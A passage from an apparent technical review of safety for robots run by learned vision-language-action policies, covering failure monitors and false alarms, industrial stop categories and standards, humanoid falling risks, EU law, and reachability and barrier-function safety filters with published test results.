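Podolinsky and colleagues' figures come from the 7 of 14 runs in which Learn-then-Test accepted a threshold. On familiar tasks, all seven runs stayed within the false-alarm limit and met the requirement to catch at least 35% of failures early. On new tasks, five stayed within the limit and four met the requirement. VLA-TuG did worse on the physical arm. Averaged over allowed false-alarm rates from zero to 40%, it caught 48% of failures early on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones. A program that raised alarms at random at the start of each rollout would average 20%.

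The main results of these four studies don't include how many seconds pass between alarm and failure. A designer would need that figure to compare with the time the robot takes to stop. A monitor that computes scores quickly can still raise an alarm too late. VLA-TuG takes 0.12 milliseconds to compute each score, but it gets new input only when the policy computes a new chunk, which happens every 0.4 seconds in the LIBERO-X simulations and every 0.12 seconds on the physical arm.

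### False alarms on a production line

Suppose a packing robot runs 1,000 cycles a day and 2% of them fail. Its monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successful cycles, which is better than any of the results in the table. On an average day:

- 20 cycles fail, and the monitor catches 18 of them.
- 980 cycles succeed, and the monitor raises an alarm in 98 of them.
- Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or 16%, are genuine.

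If every alarm stops the line for two minutes while a worker checks the robot, the line is stopped for almost four hours a day, more than three of them because of false alarms. Workers who get five false alarms for every real one will probably start to ignore the monitor or switch it off.

The share of genuine alarms depends heavily on how often the robot fails. If π is the share of cycles that fail, β the share of failures caught and α the false-alarm rate, it equals

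πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

Podolinsky and colleagues used this formula to show that at least 71% of alarms would be genuine with β = 0.35 and α = 0.2, in data where about 58% of rollouts were failures. With the same β and α, that minimum falls to 3% on a line where 2% of cycles fail. Laboratory tests often include many failures because researchers need them to evaluate the monitor, so alarms look far more trustworthy than they would be on a working line.

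For half of the alarms to be genuine, the packing robot's monitor would need a false-alarm rate of 1.8% while still catching 90% of failures. Setting a conformal threshold that strict requires at least 54 successful rollouts. With exactly 54, the threshold would equal the highest peak score among them, and the monitor would probably miss more failures. Using a second monitor with the same error rates as the current one to confirm each alarm could leave about 16 genuine alarms and 10 false ones, but only if the two monitors made mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they use the same cameras or policy network.

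Alarms of this quality are better suited to triggering a minor response, such as a brief slowdown or a second check, than to shutting down the line each time. Two failures a day would still trigger no alarm, so the people nearby need protection that doesn't depend on the monitor.

### Predicting injury

None of these studies measured how well a monitor predicts injuries or hazardous failures. The physical trials of PFD came closest, since a rollout counted as failed if the experimenters ended it early for safety. But the results combine those rollouts with ones that ran out of time.

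Calibrating on successful rollouts can work against safety. The courgette-slicing robot in the earlier example swept its knife past someone's hand but completed its task, so the rollout's peak score would enter the calibration set as normal behaviour, and an alarm at that moment would count as a false alarm. If a robot instead hovered harmlessly until time ran out, that would count as a failure the monitor should catch.

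Researchers could instead label each rollout by contact force, or by how close the robot came to a person or a dummy, and calibrate on the harmless ones. Harmless rollouts are plentiful, so limiting false alarms would be fairly easy, but showing that the monitor catches hazardous failures would be harder. To conclude with 90% confidence that it catches at least 90% of them, researchers would need 22 independent hazardous rollouts, and the monitor would have to raise an alarm in time in every one, since 0.9²² is just under 0.1. Laboratories have good reason to avoid such rollouts around people, so most would have to come from simulators or trials with dummies.

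Hazardous failures are presumably also much rarer than task failures. If one packing cycle in 10,000 were hazardous, the monitor in the factory example would raise about 1,160 alarms in ten days, and on average at most one of them would be for a hazardous cycle.

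## How industrial robots are stopped: safety standards and their limits

Factories have for decades protected people with circuits that stop a machine whatever its program commands, rather than relying on failure monitors. The standards for these circuits were developed around conventionally programmed arms on fixed bases. Much of what they require also suits an arm run by a learned policy, but the standards are much harder to apply to a robot that has to balance.

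### Cutting power, braking and holding

Engineers sort stops into three categories by what happens to the motors' power:

- Category 0: the power goes off at once, and mechanical brakes clamp the joints.
- Category 1: the motors slow the arm under control, and the power goes off once it is still.
- Category 2: the motors slow the arm and then hold it still with the power on.

A category 0 stop, which cuts power to the motors immediately, depends on the fewest parts and works even when the motor controller has failed. But cutting the power can also do harm. Suppose an arm is holding a 20-kilogram casting one metre above the floor with an electromagnet. If the stop also switches off the magnet, the casting hits the floor 0.45 seconds later at 4.4 metres per second, or could land on the foot of the person the arm stopped to protect. A gripper that stays shut without power avoids this. *A Pathway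 Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group at the engineers' association IEEE, cites guidance that a power loss should not cause "loss of load, unexpected motion, or other hazards".

Brakes can also trap people, because someone pinned against a table can't push a locked arm away. This is presumably one reason why the main international standard for industrial arms, ISO 10218-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, 2025), has a clause on moving a robot without drive power. ISO 10218-2 covers the installation of these arms.

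A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so the robot keeps hold of the casting but can start moving again. A separate function therefore monitors the stopped robot and cuts the power if a joint moves.

### Normal, protective and emergency stops

The categories describe how a robot stops, but engineers also distinguish stops by purpose. An operator uses a normal stop at the end of a shift, for example. A safety function triggers a protective stop automatically, for instance when someone opens a gate. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand.

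IBF Solutions' guide *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 made the normal stop a safety function too. The robot must not let go of its load during a normal stop. The change should also discourage workers from routinely using the emergency stop.

By default, the new edition requires a protective stop to be more reliable than an emergency stop. An emergency stop helps only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button, so designers shouldn't rely on it as the main protection. A protective stop, by contrast, may have to work every time someone walks up to the robot.

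### What a performance level measures

Performance levels grade safety functions from a (lowest) to e (highest) by how often they fail dangerously, meaning that they leave the machine running when it should stop. Level d, the default for a protective stop, corresponds to between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million. Level c, the default for an emergency stop, allows up to three in a million hours. Some standards use safety integrity levels (SIL) instead, and SIL 2 covers the same range as level d.

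Engineers calculate such figures from the failure rates of the parts, the redundancy in the circuit and its ability to detect its own faults, rather than by running a robot for millions of hours. For example, a gate switch can have two channels, either of which can stop the robot. The channels check each other, and if their signals differ, the robot stops and can't restart.

Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and the checks find a failed channel after 12 hours on average. Independent failures would then disable both channels at a rate of

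2 × 10⁻⁵ × (10⁻⁵ × 12) = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

The rate at which both channels fail independently is far lower than level d requires. But some causes, such as overheating, disable both channels at once. If these shared causes account for 2% of failures, they add 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is far more than independent failures add and puts the function in level d.

### Why a learned policy normally sits outside

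Redundancy does little to prevent a neural network's errors, because two copies of the network make nearly all the same mistakes. Running the copies on separate computers protects against a broken chip, but both could still mistake a hand for a cup.

Self-checking doesn't help much either, because a policy can reach for a missing bottle even when its computer is working properly. Prather and Keller point out that performance levels suit random hardware failures, but complex behaviour can be dangerous without any malfunction. They recommend borrowing the car industry's practice of separately analysing whether a system's intended behaviour is good enough.

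The remaining option is testing. By the rule of thumb from the physical trials, showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails dangerously less than once in a million hours would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years for one robot running continuously. Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, has logged more than 65,000 hours in customers' buildings, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Even without a dangerous failure, that many hours would show only that the rate was below about one in 22,000 hours. After each update to the policy, it would also be unclear whether the earlier hours still counted.

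The usual answer is to treat the policy as an untrusted source of commands and put limits around it:

- Speed: a safety controller calculates the arm's speed from its own joint readings and triggers a protective stop above a set value.
- Workspace: the same controller stops the arm at a boundary, which may be a mechanical stop or a limit in assessed software.
- Force: the controller limits how hard the arm can push, or stops it on contact.

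The policy must have no way to change these limits. If it does, they are only as reliable as the policy.

Such limits work without any understanding of the scene, but for the same reason they can't prevent every danger. The courgette-slicing robot could have swept its knife past a hand at a permitted speed, inside the permitted workspace, without touching anything. Force limits can also be unreliable with learned policies. Many arms estimate contact force from the effort of their motors, after subtracting the expected weight of the load, and this estimate may be wrong if the policy picks up an unfamiliar object such as a full flask.

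### How far away the robot must start to stop

If a robot must be still before a person reaches it, the safety system has to react while the person is some distance away. The minimum distance is

S = v_h(t_r + t_b) + v_r·t_r + d_b + C

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the system's reaction time, t_b the braking time, d_b the braking distance and C the allowances. The allowances cover errors in the measured positions and how far someone can reach past a sensor before it detects them.

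In one example, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot brakes evenly over 0.4 seconds.

- The person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres.
- The robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 metres before it starts to brake.
- It covers another ½ × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2 metres while braking.

The total is 1.1 metres before allowances. Most of it is the distance the person covers before the robot stops, so a quick stop matters more than you would expect from the robot's braking distance alone.

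If the stop depended on π0 detecting the person in its camera images, the reaction could take 0.57 seconds and the distance would grow to 2.3 metres. π0 might also fail to recognise the danger. A dedicated sensor wired to a safety controller avoids both problems.

Slowing the robot also helps. At 0.25 metres per second, the highest value ISO 10218-2 allows for its reduced-speed function, the same brakes would stop it in only 0.1 seconds, and the distance would shrink to 0.36 metres. Speed and separation monitoring is based on this idea, with the robot slowing as a person approaches and stopping if they come too close.

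### When contact is allowed

ISO 10218-2 allows some robots to touch people if the force and pressure (force per unit of area) stay within set limits. Force limits matter most for broad surfaces, such as the side of a robot arm, and pressure limits matter most for edges and points. The standard also distinguishes contact that clamps a body part from contact that pushes it aside.

*Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a guide to humanoid robot safety from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, gives example force limits for contact without lasting clamping: 220 newtons for the belly, 280 for the hand and fingers, and 440 for the thigh and knee. These limits are set at the onset of pain, so exceeding them doesn't necessarily cause an injury.

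The institute then measured a Unitree G1, a small humanoid 1.32 metres tall that weighs 35 kilograms. When its hand followed a programmed downward movement of about 30 centimetres in 0.7 seconds, the peak force averaged 190 newtons. At twice the speed it was about 500 newtons. In a simple spring model the peak force is

F = v√(μk)

where v is the impact speed, k the stiffness of the contact and μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) combines the moving masses of the robot and the body part. Doubling the speed should therefore have given only 380 newtons. The gap is a good reason to measure forces on the actual robot.

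Walking at about 1 metre per second, the G1 hit the sensor with 530 newtons at its belly and 420 at its knee. The sensor's stiffness was 75 newtons per millimetre, closer to that of a human hand than a belly. A person's belly would compress more and lower the peak force, so comparing 530 newtons with the 220-newton limit overstates the excess. Fraunhofer IPA expects reversible injuries from lighter collisions with the G1, but warns that larger humanoids could cause irreversible ones.

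Prather and Keller explain that the limits are also meant only for planned collaboration with a single arm, not for chance contact with bystanders. ISO 10218 applies only to workplaces that exclude the public and where everyone present is a working adult. Designers therefore can't simply apply its limits to a learned policy in a shop or a kitchen.

### What changed in 2025

The 2011 edition required performance level d, with redundant hardware, for nearly every safety function. The 2025 edition, which replaced it, sets a separate default for each function, and a designer who wants to depart from a default must carry out a fuller risk assessment. Very weak robots now form a separate class with lower requirements, usually level b, and qualify for it through a test of their maximum force. The revision also added cybersecurity requirements and incorporated most of the earlier specification for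 robots that work alongside people.

That specification used the term "collaborative robot", which ISO has since dropped because only a complete application can be collaborative. An arm that is harmless with a sponge is dangerous with a knife. This is a problem for VLAs, which are attractive because they can pick up whatever the instruction mentions. A risk assessment covers particular tools and objects, so a policy that picks up something else has changed the application without anyone assessing it. Designers could restrict which objects are within reach, but that gives up some of the VLA's flexibility.

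The European Union listed the new edition as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026. Manufacturers who follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

### Robots that fall when the power goes

A dynamically stable robot, such as a two-legged humanoid, has no safe state equivalent to a robot arm with its brakes on. Prather and Keller conclude that engineers must assume a humanoid's pose is unstable even when every joint is locked. The humanoids in the database they used have an average height of 163 centimetres and an average weight of 66 kilograms. If a rigid pole of that height toppled over, its tip would hit the ground at 6.9 metres per second. A falling robot would probably crumple and land differently, but a toddler underneath would still be in serious danger.

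A safety system can therefore cause the hazard it is meant to prevent. Agility Robotics admits in *Built for the Real World* that an early external safety controller could make Digit fall when communication failed. The later design has an onboard safety controller, separate from the main control system, and a category 1 stop. After someone presses the emergency stop, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

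Keeping the motors on helps only while the balance control works, and may not prevent a fall if a fault in that control caused the stop. Balancing therefore becomes part of the safety function, and Prather and Keller found no standard test that could validate it. They also doubt that failures per hour are the right measure, because whether a robot keeps its balance depends on the floor, the load and how hard something pushes it.

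Designers have several options, and can combine them:

| Option | What must keep working | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crouch, kneel or sit | Motors, power and balance control until the robot is down | Takes time, and moving limbs can hit or trap someone |
| Curl up, whatever the surroundings | Motors and enough power | The robot may still topple onto someone |
| Fall away from people | The same, plus sensors that locate people | A detection error could direct the fall at a person |
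| Keep a wider clearance | Sensors that detect people early | Needs a lot of floor space |
| Guard the robot with barriers | The barrier and its gate switch | The robot can't share a workspace |

Prather and Keller's report includes a possible scale for a robot's response to an emergency stop or power loss. It runs from cutting the power (level 0), through braking (1), curling up (2) and choosing a safe movement based on the surroundings (3), to always moving so that a sudden failure would endanger nobody (4). A higher level can be harder to assess. Curling up is the same movement each time, so engineers can test it repeatedly, while level 3 relies on the robot's perception in the kind of confusing situation that may have caused the alarm.

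The same report suggests, as an example of clearance, a zone whose radius is the robot's height, adjusted for its speed. If the robot in the earlier calculation were a humanoid of average height that needed a full second to come to rest on both feet, the separation distance would be 2.4 metres, and adding its height would bring it to about 4 metres. A circle of that radius covers about 50 square metres. A fence takes less room because it keeps people out, so the robot doesn't need time to react to them, but the fence must also withstand the robot falling against it.

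Earlier versions of Agility's Digit robot worked behind barriers. The company's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Claims Journal that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls" (presumably in feet, or about 19 square metres). In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. The robot detects people and stops or sits down if necessary. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of gravity, which lets it power off safely if its base of support is wide enough.

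In March 2025, Agility Robotics announced that Digit's safety controller provides functions at performance level d. This rating applies to a particular function, across the whole chain from sensor to motor, so it doesn't show that Digit balances or detects people equally reliably. The account of Digit 5 describes a design goal, with no independent certificate. Fraunhofer IPA stated in October 2025 that humanoids had no certified safety functions like those of robot arms built to work beside people.

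Some engineers want to rely less on full stops. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, argues that a category 0 stop can make a walking humanoid fall, and that robots should first slow down, pause or change route. He is right about the risk of falling, but his proposal depends on software judging the context correctly, which is hard to assess, and his company has a commercial interest in robot safety systems. Trying these gentler responses first can reduce the number of falls, but the robot still needs a full stop as a last resort.

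### A standard for balancing robots

No existing ISO standard fits an industrial humanoid. The standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the standard for personal care robots doesn't cover industrial sites. An American standard for mobile robots, R15.08, could include legged machines, but it treats tipping over as a problem caused by heavy or badly placed loads.

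ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, or ISO 25785-1, should fill the gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on two legs, four legs or wheels, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It therefore does not cover homes, shops and hospitals that admit the public. It also excludes robots whose travel an operator entirely controls, which seems to rule out some of the humanoids that people steer remotely to record demonstrations. A second part will cover installing the robots for particular applications.

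By June 2026 the draft standard had reached stage 30.20, at which committee members comment on it. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, dates the start to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would end in 2028. Fraunhofer IPA expects publication in the same year. Until then, the requirements can change and manufacturers can't certify robots against the standard.

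One difficulty for the drafters is an existing rule that stopping must not introduce new hazards. A humanoid may have to step or swing its arms to avoid falling, and either movement could hit someone. Prather and Keller argue that engineers can reduce the risk of instability in these robots but can't eliminate it.

China may move faster. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), published by the Xinhua news agency on 2 December, reports that the industry ministry is consulting on plans for nine mandatory humanoid standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety. ISO standards, by contrast, are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The Chinese plans are still proposals to write standards, and don't yet settle how a robot should fall.

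### European law on learned safety functions

The EU Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 (Northern Ireland Department for the Economy, *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact*, 2026). It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour", even if the manufacturer follows a harmonised standard. Control systems with such behaviour must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a network that stops learning before it is sold.

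The law makes roughly the same distinction as the engineers. It treats a camera network that detects people and triggers a stop as performing a safety function, but not AI that serves only automation, performance or convenience. A learned policy that moves an arm inside independently assessed limits might therefore not fall under the strictest rules, though this would depend on whether its failure could still endanger someone. The question will arise in practice with Agility's Digit 5, which uses AI to detect people, as the company plans to expand in Europe from early 2027.

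Until July 2026, the EU's AI Act was due to apply its rules for high-risk AI directly to machinery. An amendment moved that task to the Machinery Regulation. Under the amendment, which IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reproduces, the European Commission must add matching requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents.

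Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers' safeguards uncertain for two years. They give the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, with no record of why. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the general safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime. Both are right. A manufacturer must still make the forklift safe, but until the new requirements apply, machinery law will cover the data behind its braking system less fully than the AI Act would have.

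## Mathematical guarantees for fallback controllers

A protective stop helps only if it starts early enough. For a given robot and hazard, control theorists can calculate the set of situations from which a fallback controller can still prevent harm, and have that controller take over before the robot leaves the set. If their assumptions hold, the robot provably never reaches the hazard, however badly the learned policy behaves. Researchers have recently put such safeguards around VLAs, mostly on simulated arms, with a few trials on physical arms and legged robots. Many of the robots still collided with things, usually because an assumption had failed.

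### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) characterises as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Normally, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine. A decision module switches to a simple, verified controller when necessary. For a robot run by a VLA, the learned policy would be the complex controller and the fallback controller would be the simple one.

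*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and tuned for performance. Its secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary controller can handle.

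The decision module rejects any command that might take the machine into a state from which the simple controller couldn't recover, and allows all others without judging whether they are correct. This suits VLAs well, because a program can calculate whether the arm could still stop after an action chunk, even though it can't tell whether the chunk is the right way to fold a shirt.

Sha also says engineers must verify that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time and works despite every fault they have planned for. A fallback controller that had to wait for the VLA's graphics card would break the timing requirement.

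### The region from which a robot can recover

Let x be the state of the robot and its surroundings, u an action, f(x, u) the state that follows, and F the set of failure states, such as those where the gripper is touching someone's face. A set of states C is control-invariant if it contains no state in F and, from every x in C, at least one action u keeps f(x, u) in C. A robot that starts in C can therefore stay there forever by taking such an action at every step.

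Designers need such a set for the fallback controller they actually have. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses a standard construction. A state x belongs to C if running the fallback controller from x for H steps keeps the robot out of F at every step and leaves it in T at the last one. T is a set of safe states, such as standing still with the brakes on, in which the fallback controller can keep the robot indefinitely.

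The safety filter carries out the policy's action u if f(x, u) is in C, and otherwise uses the fallback controller. The proof that the robot never leaves C is short:

1. The robot starts in C.
2. If the filter accepts an action, the next state is in C, because that is what the filter checked.
3. If the filter refuses, the fallback controller takes the first step of a plan that avoids F and ends in T. The rest of the plan still avoids F, and the robot can stay in T for one more step, so the next state is also in C.
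4. The same argument applies at every later step.

The proof does not depend on how the policy chose u, so it holds for a network of any size or quality, in familiar and unfamiliar scenes, as long as x, f, F and T are correct.

A fallback controller that waits for visible danger can take over too late. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated task in which an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one sequence, the red blocks had visibly fallen at step 28, but the analysis classed their fall as unavoidable from step 14, when they began to tip, so the fallback controller had to take over before then.

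*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) points out that the decision module also has to choose when to give control back to the policy. If it does so as soon as the robot re-enters C, the policy may repeat the same dangerous action, and control can switch back and forth. Engineers call this chattering, and a common remedy is to require a wider safety margin for giving control back to the policy than for taking it away.

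### A braking example

Suppose a robot approaches a fixed obstacle at speed v, can brake at a, and takes a time τ to react. To stop before contact, it must start reacting at a distance d of at least

d = vτ + v²/(2a)

At 1 m/s, with braking of 2 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the robot needs 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 metres to stop. If it switched to the fallback only 0.2 metres from the obstacle, it would travel half that distance before braking and hit the obstacle at 0.77 m/s.

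Suppose the robot picks up an unexpectedly heavy load that halves its braking to 1 m/s². It now needs 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 metres to stop. With the switch still set to 0.35 metres, it would hit the obstacle at 0.71 m/s, even though the software worked as designed. The guarantee no longer holds because it assumed the robot could brake at 2 m/s².

With the original brakes, a filter that checked the motion only once per half-second chunk could need 0.85 metres. For a moving obstacle, such as a person, the separation formula for industrial robots applies instead.

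Calculating the safe region takes one equation for braking in a straight line, but is much harder for a seven-joint arm in a cluttered kitchen. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) compares three main approaches, which differ in how much they compute beforehand and how large a region they find.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Reachability analysis computes the whole region in advance. Let ℓ(x) be a safety margin that is negative inside F, such as the distance to the obstacle. The value function V satisfies

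V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it takes the best possible actions from now on. If V(x) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. In the braking example, V is d − vτ − v²/(2a), so the condition V ≥ 0 gives the same stopping distance as before. The calculation also gives a fallback action for every state, which is the action that maximises V.

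This method finds the largest possible control-invariant set, so it interferes with the policy as little as any safe method can. However, it can require too much computation, because an exact solution usually needs a grid over all states. With 100 values per variable, a grid for distance and speed has 10,000 points, while one for the angles and speeds of seven joints has 100¹⁴, or 10²⁸. Adding a constraint, such as another obstacle, also requires computing V again.

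### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids the grid. Engineers choose a function h that is positive inside a safe region and zero on its boundary, and require every action to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The closer the robot gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's own, by minimising ‖u − u_policy‖².

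*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, a barrier-function filter for VLAs, which used α = 10 per second. If h is the clearance in metres, the gripper may approach at up to 1 m/s from 10 centimetres away and up to 0.1 m/s from 1 centimetre. The calculation took 0.36 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of the control cycle.

Finding a valid h is the hard part. Slowing down along the limit just described requires a deceleration of αv. At 1 m/s, this is 10 m/s², five times what the robot in the braking example can achieve. Clearance alone is therefore not a valid barrier for that robot, and h would have to include the stopping distance. AEGIS assumes that the gripper moves at exactly the commanded velocity, which is reasonable for a slow, lightly loaded arm.

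Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, use related functions to find a Simplex system's recoverable region. These methods may find a region smaller than the largest possible one. A barrier filter can also leave the robot safe but stuck in front of an obstacle, because it computes only one step ahead and doesn't plan a way around.

### Predictive safety filters

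A predictive safety filter searches for a backup plan at every control step. It chooses actions u₀, u₁, … that minimise

‖u₀ − u_policy‖²

subject to three conditions: each state follows from the last according to f, no state is in F, and the final state is in T. The robot carries out only u₀, then the filter plans again. If it finds no new plan in time, the robot follows the rest of the old one, which still leads to a safe state.

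Designers do not have to describe the safe region beforehand, so the filter can account for an obstacle that has just appeared, provided the old plan still avoids it. But the robot has to solve an optimisation problem many times a second, and the model must stay accurate over the whole plan. The plan must also be long enough for the robot to stop. From 1 m/s, the robot in the braking example needs 0.6 seconds to react and stop, or 30 steps at 50 per second. With a shorter limit, the filter would find no plan that ends at standstill, so it would block fast movements that are safe.

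### Barrier filters around VLAs

AEGIS first gives a vision-language model the instruction and a camera image, and the model identifies the obstacle most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. AEGIS then locates the obstacle with a detector and uses depth measurements to represent it as a cloud of 3D points. It fits an ellipsoid around these points and treats the gripper as another ellipsoid. The barrier function h measures the gap between the two ellipsoids.

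Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has identified the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose both objects. The second condition can fail because their software removes stray measurements by discarding the 20% of points farthest from the centre, and some of those points may belong to the obstacle.

They tested AEGIS on π0.5 in SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks, and others have since used the same benchmark and policy:

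- English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, apply the barrier condition to the whole chunk. They correct the chunk while the network is still generating it, so that the network can adapt the rest of the movement.
- Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, add a route around the obstacle and back to the original path.
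- Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, track obstacles at every step and add tests in which they move.

The table gives average percentages of simulated attempts.

| Test | Collisions, unfiltered | Collisions, filtered | Success, unfiltered | Success, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: gripper can't rotate | 81 | 22 | 51 | 68 |
| Hu and colleagues: full movement | 83 | 31 | 58 | 68 |
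| English and colleagues | 81 | 17 | 51 | 82 |
| Park, Hong and colleagues: AEGIS retested | – | 35 | – | 63 |
| Park, Hong and colleagues: with route | – | 31 | – | 65 |
| Park, Zhang and colleagues: moving obstacles, positions fixed at the start | 76 | 71 | 69 | 64 |
| Park, Zhang and colleagues: moving obstacles, positions updated | 76 | 27 | 69 | 69 |

The filters prevent most collisions with fixed obstacles and usually improve task success, because a robot that knocks over a carton often can't finish the job. But even in the best result, the robot still collides in about one attempt in six, far more often than the word "guarantee" suggests.

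Perception errors, which Hu and colleagues mainly blame for the remaining collisions, are probably only part of the explanation. English and colleagues took the obstacles' exact positions from the simulator and still had collisions in 17% of attempts. Park, Zhang and colleagues also gave a filter the exact starting positions of fixed obstacles, and the average collision rate was about 21%. All these filters protect only the gripper, so the forearm or elbow can still hit something. The comparison between English and colleagues' method and AEGIS is also unfair, because only AEGIS had to find the obstacles from images.

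A filter can also cause distribution shift. Hu and colleagues observed that AEGIS sometimes pushed the gripper to heights that were rare in the training data, where the VLA behaved erratically. With full movement, the filter cut success on the longest tasks from 54.3% to 46.3%. The route planned by Park, Hong and colleagues is meant to return the robot to familiar states, but it raised the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision only from 47.2% to 49.7%. Their percentages imply 320 attempts per method, so the gain is eight attempts and could easily be chance.

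A filter given the exact position of everything at the start barely reduced collisions once an obstacle moved. Updating the positions at every step reduced collisions much more, but took 49 of the 50 milliseconds available. If no permitted action exists, the filter commands zero movement, which may not prevent a collision if the obstacle is still moving towards the arm.

Fewer trials have used physical robots. Hu and colleagues ran AEGIS on a Franka arm in two tasks and report that it avoided obstacles that the unfiltered policy hit, but give no counts. *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture* (2026) tested a barrier filter on a four-legged Vision 60 robot that followed spoken or written commands indoors and outdoors. The collision rate fell from 0.67 to 0.20 on simple tasks and from 0.91 to 0.08 on complex ones. Most of the remaining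 collisions involved thin wires, table edges, narrow poles and objects in the laser scanner's blind spots, which were missing from the robot's map.

### Filters learned from images

Ellipsoids are little help with hazards such as spilling. Nakamura and colleagues therefore trained models of both the hazard and the motion on camera images. Their world model is a network that compresses images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. People labelled images that showed a failure, and a classifier learned to recognise the matching latent states. Another network then learned an approximate reachability value V from the world model's predictions.

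In the block-lifting simulation, the filter reduced toppling from 36% to 20% of 50 attempts, and safe success rose from 64% to 80%. The physical test used a Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles. A policy trained on bad demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet.

The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and a new tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from classic and peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer. With the classic bag, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late. It probably failed because the world model had learned how one kind of bag moves, so its predictions were wrong for another. This is the same problem as the heavy load in the braking example, though less obvious.

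The training data for the bag test included 150 demonstrations in which the robot spilled the sweets on purpose. Data on injuries to people can't be collected this way. Nakamura and colleagues say that their implementation has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and V can each be wrong.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) treats situations where the world model is uncertain as failures to avoid, and estimates that uncertainty from disagreement between several predictors. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show how this estimate can fail. In their simulation, a car moved 1.5 times as fast as usual in a slippery zone that was absent from the training data. The predictors made similar predictions because they had all learned the same motion, and the car crashed.

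Their alternative compares each prediction with what the cameras then record. If recent errors are as large as q, the filter considers every latent state within q of its next prediction ẑ and uses the worst value:

V̄ = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

A larger error makes the filter more cautious, and in the car example the filter intervened early enough. But the error doesn't appear until the robot is already sliding, so this works only if enough room remains. The filter also caps q at a value set from earlier runs, and a new situation may produce errors larger than that cap.

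### Which guarantees survive learned perception

The Simplex proof assumes that the filter has the true state x. When a network estimates x from images, the proof holds only if the network's error is bounded, and such a bound is hard to justify in an unfamiliar kitchen. Speed and workspace limits based on the robot's joint sensors are unaffected.

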